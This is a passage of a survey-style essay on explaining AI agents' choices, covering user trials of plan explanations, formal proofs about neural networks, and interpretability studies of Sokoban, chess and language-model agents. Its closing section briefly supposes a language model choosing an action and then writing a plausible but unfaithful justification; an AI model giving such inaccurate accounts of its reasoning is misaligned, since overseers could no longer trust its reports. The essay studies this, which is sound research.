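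Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues (2022), in *VizXP*, asked whether pictures make such corrections easier to follow. The task was to deliver a package with trucks and aeroplanes. Some people had learned that aeroplanes could fly between any two places, when in fact they could fly only between hubs. Others had the wrong starting place for the package. Everyone received a written explanation of the mistake, and about half also saw a map and a diagram that highlighted the steps that didn't work and the conditions they lacked. The results for the 170 people in the analysis were:

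| Measure | Text and graphics | Text only | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly, out of 7 | 5.40 | 4.76 | yes (p = 0.022) |
| People who corrected their plan | 70.1% | 62.7% | no (p = 0.303) |

The graphics raised people's scores by about two thirds of a question. They may also have helped people correct their plans, but that difference wasn't significant. Kumar and colleagues expect that it would be in a larger trial, which assumes that the difference would stay the same size. They also report that 11 people answered at least six questions correctly but still submitted a faulty plan, which they attribute to mistakes in entering the plan. If so, the plans measure understanding less accurately than the questions do.

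The trial had no group without explanations, so it shows only that one presentation was better than the other. That is still useful for judging proofs, because if the same correction is easier to understand with a map, a disappointing result for a proof could be due to how the researchers presented it.

### Which goals have to go

Some people want to know why a plan leaves out something they care about, rather than what an action is for. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations of this kind in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*. In one of their three tasks, a parent has to fit shopping, sports and music lessons into one afternoon, and there isn't time for everything. If the user asks why they can't go shopping before sports, the program answers that they then couldn't take their child to the music lesson.

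The program finds these answers by computing the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. If a set consists of the music lesson and shopping before sports, the user can have either one but not both. This contrastive explanation covers every possible plan, whereas replanning gives the user a single alternative.

In each task, 40 people tried to find the most valuable combination of goals. They chose which goals to insist on, a planner looked for a plan, and they revised their choice. Half of them could also ask the program questions. Everyone could earn a bonus of up to £2.50, depending on the value of the plan they found.

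People who could ask questions tended to find better plans. The advantage was clearest in the task about the parent's afternoon. It was smaller in a delivery task, where it appeared after about 12 minutes, and in a Mars rover task, where it had disappeared after about 21 minutes. The rover task was the hardest, and people who had used the program in an earlier task did better at it. The value of a plan is a more demanding measure than satisfaction, because people can't improve it just by feeling that they understand.

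However, the researchers excluded 11 of the 50 people assigned to the explanation group because those 11 never asked a question and so hadn't used the explanations. In the other group, they excluded only two of 36, for not completing the study properly. People who don't ask questions may also be less motivated to look for a good plan, so excluding them from only one group could make the explanations look more effective than they were.

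People who asked more questions also tended to do better, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant in any of the three tasks. On average, participants rated the helpfulness of being able to ask questions at 5.5 out of 7 or higher.

The group without explanations wrote down what they would have liked to ask, and causal chains would have answered few of their questions. Seven people wanted to know which goals conflicted, and three asked about particular actions, such as why a certain truck had to go to the bank. The most common request, from 13 people, was for basic facts about the task, such as whether a truck could go back the way it came, which a proof assumes without explaining. Eifler and colleagues think many of these questions came up because people had spent little time learning the task, which would also be true of many users of a new system.

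### Explanations that persuade

An older study of expert systems compared kinds of explanation that differ much like MYCIN's rules and XPLAIN's reasons for them. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, L. Richard Ye and Paul Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system and let them see three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the rules that had led to a conclusion, a justification gave the reasons behind those rules, and a strategy explanation described the system's overall approach to the problem.

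Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's conclusions, and justifications did so most effectively. The auditors were persuaded more by a good reason than by a trace, which is the most direct record of the three of how the system reached its conclusion. We would expect this from people who want to know whether advice is sound. But the study measured changes in belief, and people can also come to believe bad advice, so it doesn't show that justifications helped the auditors tell correct conclusions from wrong ones.

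The main finding of a 2009 study by Lim, Dey and Avrahami, as Muggleton and colleagues summarise it, was that people understood a system better and trusted it more when they learned why it had behaved as it did. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to less understanding. People may often ask for these contrastive explanations, but they can learn less about how the system works from a list of what didn't happen.

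### Trials with learned agents

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Andrew Anderson, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues tested two of the methods for explaining learned agents. Their 124 participants, who were not experts in machine learning, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, and a fourth saw both. The researchers then scored how well participants understood how the agent made its decisions.

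Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars did significantly better than the group that saw neither. A larger trial might have detected a smaller benefit from either one alone, but this result doesn't support the idea that people will understand an agent once they can see the parts of its Q-values. The two methods supply different information, so it makes sense that people needed both.

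Madumal and colleagues tested their action-influence models in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2020). 120 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II, received explanations, and then predicted what the agent would do. Those given causal explanations did better than those given two other types of explanation.

This trial comes closest to showing that a causal chain helps people predict a learned agent. Such an explanation might link building a barracks to having more soldiers, and having more soldiers to winning. But the chain describes the game, and knowing how the game works makes a competent player easier to predict, however that player chooses its actions. The trial therefore supports using these explanations to justify an agent's actions, but it doesn't test whether they accurately describe how the agent chose them.

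### Plausible plans from language models

People increasingly see plans written by language models, which are easy to read but come without a proof. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2025, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju studied how people work with such plans. Their 248 participants used a language-model assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how involved participants were in each stage.

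The assistant worked well when the plan was good and people were involved where necessary in carrying it out. But people easily trusted plausible but wrong plans, even though they could read every step. A plan can leave out a precondition and still sound sensible, and readers may not notice the omission. The study compared levels of involvement, not explanations, so it doesn't show whether a proof checked against a correct planning model would have helped people find the mistakes.

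### The missing comparison

None of these trials compared a planner's proof with a value-based explanation of the same behaviour. We can't compare the two using results from separate trials either, because the home-theatre trial measured confidence, the trial of reward bars measured understanding, and the participants were doing different tasks. A proof might have done better in the strategy game, and reward bars would have been little use to someone connecting home-theatre cables.

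The robot's task would allow a fair comparison. All participants could watch the robot take the key, unlock the door and enter. One group would get the proof, another the expected rewards for each action, a third both, and a fourth neither. The explanations would have to use the same names and be about equally long, because differences in naming or length could affect the result. Participants would then predict what the robot does in new situations.

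Which explanation does better in a trial could depend on the situations people are asked about. If the porter's fee falls to 0.05, someone who knows the expected rewards can predict that the robot will now call him, but the proof doesn't include the fee. If the lock is replaced by one that needs no key, someone with the proof can see that the robot no longer has a reason to take the key, but someone who has only the figure 0.81 can't. A trial would therefore need to include both kinds of question and report their scores separately.

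## If a neural network's choice can be proved, does the proof explain it?

We can prove things about learned agents as well as planners. After training, a neural network is a fixed function, so if the agent always takes the action with the highest score, the same input always leads to the same action. We can prove which action by working through the arithmetic.

Suppose a tiny network has to choose between taking the key and calling the porter. Its three inputs show whether the key is on the floor, whether the door is locked and whether the hall light is on, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network uses ReLU, a common neural network function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

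```
h1 = ReLU(key + locked − 1)
h2 = ReLU(light)
score of take-key    = h1 + h2
score of call-porter = 0.5
```

At the start, all three inputs are 1, so h1 and h2 are both 1 and take-key scores 2. Because 2 is more than 0.5, the robot takes the key. This is a complete proof, and every line matches a step in the network's calculation. The proof for a large network has the same form but may contain billions of multiplications. Anyone who checked them all would learn that the network picks take-key, which they could also have learned by watching the robot.

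### The inputs that settle the choice

A more useful proof picks out the inputs that were enough to settle the choice. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, work with abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of input features that, held at their current values, guarantee the same action whatever values the other features take. If v is the current input and N(v) is the action the network picks, a set of features E is an explanation when

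for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = N(v)

The set of all features always meets this definition, so the aim is to find smaller sets. In the tiny network, take-key scores at least 1 whenever the light is on, so "light on" is an explanation by itself. With the light off, take-key still scores 1 if the key is on the floor and the door is locked, so those two facts together are another explanation. Both sets are minimal, because neither remains an explanation if we drop any of its features. Only "light on" is a minimum explanation, meaning that no other explanation has fewer features.

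The smaller explanation reveals a fault in this robot, which tries to take the key whenever the light is on, even if there is no key on the floor, perhaps because the light was always on during training. A planner's proof for take-key would mention the key and the door but would not reveal the fault.

A program that looks for abductive explanations can miss it as well. The usual greedy method starts with all the features and tries to drop them one at a time, keeping any that the proof needs. It ends up with the key and the lock if it tries to drop the light first, but with the light if it tries the key first. Both answers are correct, but someone who saw only the key and the lock would think the robot was behaving sensibly.

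Before a feature can be dropped, a program called a verifier must prove that fixing the remaining features still guarantees the same action. This problem is NP-complete for neural networks. The greedy method attempts one such proof per feature, while finding a minimum explanation can take exponentially many.

Searching first for contrastive examples, which are sets of features whose change can alter the action, often helps. The tiny network has two minimal ones. The robot calls the porter if we remove the key and switch off the light, or if we unlock the door and switch off the light. Every explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive example, and the smallest set that does so is a minimum explanation. In this network, that set is again just the light.

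### Explaining several actions together

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so Bassan and colleagues extended the definition to runs of several steps. An explanation is then a set of features for each state in the run, and together these sets force the whole sequence of actions. The program also needs a description of which states can follow which. Suppose the key slips and the robot has to try again. None of its actions change the light, so if the light is on in the first state, it is also on in the second. "Light on" in the first state therefore explains both attempts, whereas a program that handled each step separately would list the light twice.

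Bassan and colleagues tested this on agents that they had trained to reach a target in a grid. Each state had eight features: the agent's coordinates, the target's coordinates and readings from obstacle sensors. The longest runs had 14 steps, or 112 features in total. The averages below cover only the runs that each method finished in time:

| Method | Guarantee | Average time | Average number of features | Runs finished |
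|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each step separately | valid | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Go forward, using which states can follow | minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Collect contrastive examples, working backwards | minimum | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

A more direct search for minimum explanations, which treated the whole run as one large network, finished on only 29.8% of the runs. These agents had very few inputs. For an agent that acts on camera images, every pixel could be a feature, and even a minimum explanation might be scattered pixels that mean little to anyone.

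Like saliency maps, these explanations leave out the agent's goal and the future it expects. In the grid, if an explanation includes the target's coordinates, we know that the target's position can affect the action, but not whether the agent is heading for the target or avoiding it. Two robots that make the same choice for every input have the same abductive explanations, even if they learned to pursue different goals.

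An abductive explanation, however, depends on the agent, whereas a planner's proof for take-key is valid for any agent that makes the same three moves. "Light on" explains the choice only for networks that take the key whenever the light is on. So we learn something from it about what made this robot act, but only about its inputs.

### From inputs to the parts of a network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) apply similar methods to the inside of a network. They look for a circuit, a subset of the network's parts that produces nearly the same output as the whole network when the other parts are held constant. A verifier proves that the match holds for every input within a continuous region. In their tests on image networks, extremely small changes to the input broke circuits found by testing a sample of inputs.

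The word "smallest" is as tricky here as it was for plans. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six parts. The network combines the parts with exclusive or (⊕), which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The first part computes x₂, the second and third each compute x₁, the fourth and fifth each compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, and the sixth is always 0. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂.

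The first three parts form a circuit that fails if we remove any one of them, but it still works if we remove the second and third together, because the first part is enough on its own. Taking a key to unlock an open door has the same problem. The second and fourth parts also form a circuit, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) is x₂, and neither is enough without the other. All six parts are active in the network, so a proof that a circuit is small and gives the right output doesn't show that it is the only correct account of how the network works.

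### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

If we learn nothing by checking every case, we could measure how well we understand a network by how much of that checking we can avoid. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They trained 151 of them to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They then aimed to prove, with as little computation as possible, that each network is right on at least a certain share of inputs.

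The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. To shorten it, the researchers studied how the networks worked. Each network gives much more weight, or attention, to larger numbers and copies the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4.

The researchers used this knowledge to write 102 proof strategies. One uses the network's mathematical form to check only sequences with at most three different numbers, because if the network is right on all the simpler sequences related to an input, it must be right on that input too. Shorter proofs also group numbers well below the largest. For the input 50, 12, 9, 3, such a proof can check only the worst case for 12, 9 and 3. If the network passes, its answer is right, but if it fails, the proof counts the answer as wrong even though it may be right.

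| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Small numbers grouped as well | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Further simplification of the attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives the number of values we would still need to describe the network's behaviour if we accepted the proof's assumptions. The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guaranteed accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. In the proofs after it, the guaranteed accuracy falls quickly.

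Proof length alone therefore doesn't measure understanding. The shortest proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%, which requires no understanding. A good explanation has to give a better guarantee for the same amount of work, or the same guarantee for less. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that good explanations do this. Some of their proofs assume that the attention a number gets depends only on its size, and these proofs tended to give better guarantees for networks that came closer to working that way.

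The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every simplification leaves a small error, and a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. If 100 random errors are each +1 or −1, their sum is usually around 10 in size, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for 100. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices that determine attention separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They acknowledge that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

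### Using proofs to judge explanations

Later work came closer to such insights. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described what one layer did by listing its output for every input, which Yip and colleagues count as "zero understanding" of how it works. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. This description let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without running it on every input.

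Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to take two ways of rearranging five objects and work out the result of doing one after the other. Researchers had already published different explanations of how such networks do this. Wu and colleagues turned one of them into a proof, but it showed only that each network's accuracy was at least 0%. A proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third as long as checking every input by brute force.

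For most of the rest, their proof also guaranteed about 0%. When they examined these networks, they found that many worked differently from their explanation, so the failed proofs had revealed gaps in their understanding. But a failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a more skilful translation of the explanation into a proof might give a better guarantee.

Writing each proof by hand is also slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could, in principle, derive one from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the first with a single set of features. The error after layer l is at most

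εₗ ≤ Kₗ · εₗ₋₁ + tₗ

where Kₗ is the most that the layer can magnify an earlier error and tₗ is the new error it adds. If K is 2 in every layer, the proof has to count an early error 1,024 times over after ten more layers. For a small model that writes children's stories, the method gives useful limits for single layers of one type but none for the model as a whole.

Proofs can also test whether the features are reliable. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined networks trained to imitate parts of a language model using features that people can label. In their example, a sentence about growing a pathogen activates features for that kind of "culture", but after a slight rewording the main features concern workplace culture. They used a verifier to prove a limit on how far the imitation can depart from the original in GPT-2, an early language model,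 and found large gaps, especially in later layers. Retraining one of the imitations reduced the proven limit by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of its 20 strongest features would survive a rewording. The language model may be partly responsible, because swapping one word for a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has since moved in this direction. Its *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of predicting a network's outputs from its structure more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports success with wide, untrained networks with random weights. Such an estimate doesn't have to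 cover the worst case, but unlike a proof it can be wrong.

A person may not be able to use the result. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because an algorithm will read it. Short explanations can be hard for people too. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes judging explanations by the length of their description, but acknowledges that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are a poor model of people. Mathematicians have the same trouble with proofs that computers find. *Ken Kunen* (2011), an article about the mathematician, recommends that people who use such programs look for a more conceptual version of the proof whenever that is reasonable.

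### The flagpole and its shadow

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* traces the modern discussion of scientific explanation to this deductive-nomological model. If we treat the network's weights as the laws, the arithmetic proof for take-key meets Hempel and Oppenheim's standard.

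The best-known objection concerns a flagpole. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. We can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and this seems to explain why the shadow is that long. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall. Similarly, the tiny network has the robot call the porter only when the light is off. If the robot calls him, we can deduce that the light was off, but the call doesn't explain why it was off.

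Another objection, from Wesley Salmon, concerns a man who takes birth control pills and doesn't become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so we can validly deduce that he won't, but the pills are irrelevant. A minimal explanation would leave them out, because we can deduce the same thing from the fact that he is a man. Minimality doesn't help with the flagpole, since we need both the shadow's length and the sun's angle to deduce the pole's height.

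Salmon thought that an explanation has to describe the real processes that led to the event. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* contrasts this with Hempel's account, which deals only with logical form. The arithmetic proof meets Salmon's requirement too, because it follows the network's calculation from the inputs to the action. The flagpole example shows that deduction is not enough for explanation, but it doesn't show why the arithmetic proof is no help to a reader, because that proof does run from cause to effect.

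### What an exhaustive check lacks

A planner's proof, like the list of conditions from goal regression, leaves out irrelevant facts. If the planning model had 20 more of them, an exhaustive check of the plan would have to cover all 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, but the proof would still need only the same three causal links. Proofs about neural networks differ from this in degree. An abductive explanation also leaves irrelevant features free, and the proofs by Gross and colleagues range between brute force and a short argument. A planner's proof can also move closer to brute force if the plan has thousands of steps.

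The steps in a planner's proof also correspond to facts that people recognise, such as has-key and door-open. This too is a matter of degree. In the tiny network, h1 is 1 exactly when there is a key on the floor and the door is locked, so we could name it. Most numbers inside a large network have no such simple meaning, although researchers can name some of the features they find there.

The planner's proof concludes that taking the key helps the robot get into room B, whereas the arithmetic proof concludes only that the robot takes the key. Shortening the arithmetic won't bring room B into it, because neither the inputs nor the weights refer to room B. We would have to prove something else, such as that the network gets the robot into room B from every state in which the key is on the floor. Gross and colleagues had a simple formula for the right answer, so they could prove that their networks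 succeed. For the robot, we would need a model of what its actions do. Even with that model, a program could simulate every starting state and so prove that the robot always gets in, without showing anyone what the key is for.

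## How could one show that a learned agent acted for a stated reason?

Suppose someone claims that the learned robot took the key in order to unlock the door. A program could prove that the key serves this purpose, but the proof would hold for any agent that made the same moves. To support the claim about this particular robot, we need to look inside it and test what we find:

| What we need to show | What it would look like for the robot |
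|---|---|
| The agent represents the future that the reason mentions | Before the robot moves, something in its network stands for unlocking the door later |
| Changing that representation changes the action to match | If we edit the network so that it no longer represents unlocking the door, the robot leaves the key |
| The reason predicts what the agent does in new cases | When the lock needs no key, the robot leaves the key |

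None of these is enough alone. A belief map represents the future, but the robot never uses it. An edit can change the action without involving the future, for example by altering the signal that moves the robot's arm. An account of the task can predict what any competent agent will do, however it chooses its actions. Together, the three come close to meeting Davidson's requirement that the reason caused the action.

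### Looking for a plan in a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The agent learned from reward alone, without a planning model. It is a DRC neural network with three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square of the grid. The network updates these numbers three times, called ticks, before each move.

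Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that planned ahead might store two facts about each square, the direction in which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could fill them in only after the game.

They then trained linear probes to read these facts from the network. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the stored numbers for each possible value and picks the value with the highest score. For each square, the main probes used only that square's 32 numbers and had just 160 weights. These probes predicted both facts far better than probes that received the board itself.

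This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe could solve the puzzle on its own, and we would learn nothing about the agent. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same problem by decoding all the steps of a plan at once, so that the decoder can't use its early guesses to work out later steps.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route during the game, the plan changed to a longer route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only some levels.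 These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the agent plans like this.

If the network does search for a plan, extra time should help. The researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 additional ticks, and the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate. They also designed levels in which a box and a target lie at the end of a corridor, with another target at the entrance and a box beside it. Pushing the nearby box straight onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, the shortest length tested, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first push.

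### Changing the plan

To test whether the plan affects what the agent does, Bush and colleagues edited the network's stored numbers. If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square, and w is the probe's list of weights for a value such as "never" or "down", the edit is

new g = g + w

They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short or a long route. Left alone, the agent took the short one. The researchers added "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level the long way:

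| Layer edited | Long walk | Long walk, random edit | Long push | Long push, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of a similar size also often sent the agent the long way, though their success varied widely, so disturbing the network is sometimes enough. The edits based on the probes did much better. They worked partly by closing off the short route, and success fell when the researchers left out the "never" part, especially for walking. The walking results therefore mainly show that the agent avoids squares marked "never", and are weaker evidence that it will follow any route we write into the network.

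Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating a reason. The researchers made 200 more corridor levels that the agent could not solve without extra time. They edited the network so that it represented the agent later stepping onto the target square at the entrance, and changed nothing about the box beside it. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent solved many levels it would otherwise have failed, all of which require pushing the box out of the way. We can therefore say that the agent moved the box aside because it was going to walk through the corridor, which is a claim about the agent as well as the puzzle.

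### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network of the same design and found that they could read its plan without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each storing one number per square. The researchers inspected every channel and found that many have a simple meaning. For example, a high number in a "box down" channel means the agent will push a box down from that square.

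| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box | 20 |
| Future path of the agent | 10 |
| Paths in several directions combined | 29 |
| The next action | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The 59 channels in the top three rows are the path channels. The network updates them with kernels, which are small grids of weights used to calculate a square's new number from the numbers on and around it. If a "box right" channel is active where a box stands, one kernel activates the same channel one square further to the right, and each repetition extends the route. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the targets or around corners. The kernels that turn corners have smaller weights, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

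Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and weaken it until another route can replace it. When two routes leave the same square in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other, and the stronger one usually prevails.

To test this account, the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

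They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes and the agent | 88.1% |
| Channels for the paths of boxes only | 86.3% |
| Channels for the path of the agent only | 53.2% |

The most successful edits involved channels that represent only the next action. These edits are good evidence of how the network produces a move, but not of the move's purpose, since "the next action is down" is not a reason for going down. A high success rate therefore supports a stated reason only if the edit changes the network's representation of the future described in that reason.

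Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to predict that the agent would choose a long route over a short one if the long route had a head start. The agent loses 0.1 in reward with each step, which favors short routes, but its path channels don't represent length. On their account, short routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner.

The researchers started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the agent took the shorter one. "It chose this route because it was the shortest" is therefore often a good justification, but it gives the wrong cause.

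The account is still incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues found no clear meaning for 21 channels, and they can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small, irrelevant change to an obstacle can alter the plan. Even the labelled channels match their labels only roughly. When the researchers predicted the numbers in the box-path channels from the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 0.66, although they consider this a lower bound because their formula was simple.

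They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks trained from different random starts, but all had the same design and played the same game. Bush and colleagues give some evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man.

### Is the recovered plan as good as a proof?

The plan in the Sokoban network resembles a planner's proof because it connects the current move to later ones and to a target. Unlike a proof, it is also backed by experimental evidence that it helped produce the move, but it doesn't list preconditions.

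To push a box up, the agent has to stand below it. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the plan first takes a box up through a corridor, then switches to a longer route. The researchers explain the switch by noting that the agent could not have got below the box at the corridor's entrance. This is probably right, but the probes show only the old and new arrows, and the precondition comes from the researchers' knowledge of the game. The kernels do encode some rules of movement. They extend a route to where a push would take the box, and they stop the route at walls. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as part of a learned model of what actions do.

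Language models may represent preconditions more directly. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that models trained to write plans encode whether an action is valid in a form a linear probe can decode. An action is valid when its preconditions hold, but we can't tell from validity alone which precondition is missing.

The recovered plan answers "why this rather than that?" better than a proof does, at least when the network evaluated both options. We can watch two routes form and one suppress the other. But the answer may not be a good reason. In one of Taufeeque and colleagues' levels, two routes were equally good, and the network took the one that began by going down because its weights favour down over right. Similarly, the greedy planner took the key because of the order of a list.

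Networks that play other games also seem to consider alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that a chess network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. But if the alternative a user has in mind never appeared in the network, we would have to plan it separately to make a comparison.

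Bush and colleagues also had to choose the two facts to look for, and they knew where to look because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) tested whether AI systems could do this work themselves. Chung also co-wrote the Sokoban study. Du and Chung gave a team of AI agents the game and the trained network and asked whether the network plans, but withheld the earlier results.

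On average, the team rediscovered 75.8% of the findings. It was better at finding representations than at changing them, and it missed that the network plans from both ends. Other AI research systems rediscovered between 6.1% and 19.2%, apparently because they chose unsuitable concepts early on to probe for. Researchers can therefore miss an agent's plan if they don't probe for the right concepts.

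### Plans that don't decide the action

Finding a plan inside an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network that selects moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They calculated which move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In some puzzles, a middle layer finds the winning move, but the full network plays a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles".

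The network looks ahead normally in these puzzles. Probes can read a later move of the winning line, and disturbing the squares involved lowers the probability of the winning first move. But late layers increasingly favour safe play, and 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it found the right move in 71.7% of them.

To show that a plan explains an agent's action, we have to show that changing the plan changes which action the agent takes. Editing the winning line changed the network's output, but only the probability of a move that the network didn't choose. The edits therefore don't show that the network acted on that line.

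We also can't explain the network's move by assuming that it picked the one with the highest value, although that explanation would be correct for the robot. A separate output of the network estimates the chance of winning from a position, and in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents built on three language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In one task, the agent navigated a 5-by-5 grid, seeing only the cells next to it. A linear probe read the relative values of the four possible moves from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In 34% to 58% of the states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

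The researchers had trained the probe on the correct distances to the goal, so it shows that the model's activations contain enough information to rank the moves, but not that the model ranks them this way when it chooses. Editing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the choice. Luo and colleagues had more success with edits based on how the activations change naturally when one option becomes better than another. In a simulated shopping task, a controller that used these edits raised the largest model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

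Some agents may have no plan. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play noughts and crosses. The models improved greatly, but the researchers found only weak representations of strategic situations such as a forced block or a guaranteed win. The models mostly came to rely on information already in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. When a board is rotated or reflected, the best move changes in the same way, but the models chose matching moves little more than half the time.

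These results make it doubtful that the models chose their moves by strategic reasoning, but they don't rule out planning. Nagar and Tan tested a list of concepts, and a model could represent future moves in a form not on that list. An agent without a plan can still play well, and we can justify its moves by what they achieve, but we shouldn't say that it made a move in order to win two moves later.

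### Reasons in writing

Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning before they act. If the robot worked this way, it might write that the door is locked and the key will unlock it, so it will take the key. This text contains the same steps as the proof tree, in ordinary language. We can check each step against a planning model, and if every step is correct, the text is a justification.

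To be a causal explanation, the text also has to be faithful. A language model could choose the key first and then write a plausible argument for it. A plan can also affect what a model writes before any of the plan appears in the text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers found a planned word inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model wrote the line it was meant for. When they suppressed or replaced the word, the model wrote a different line.

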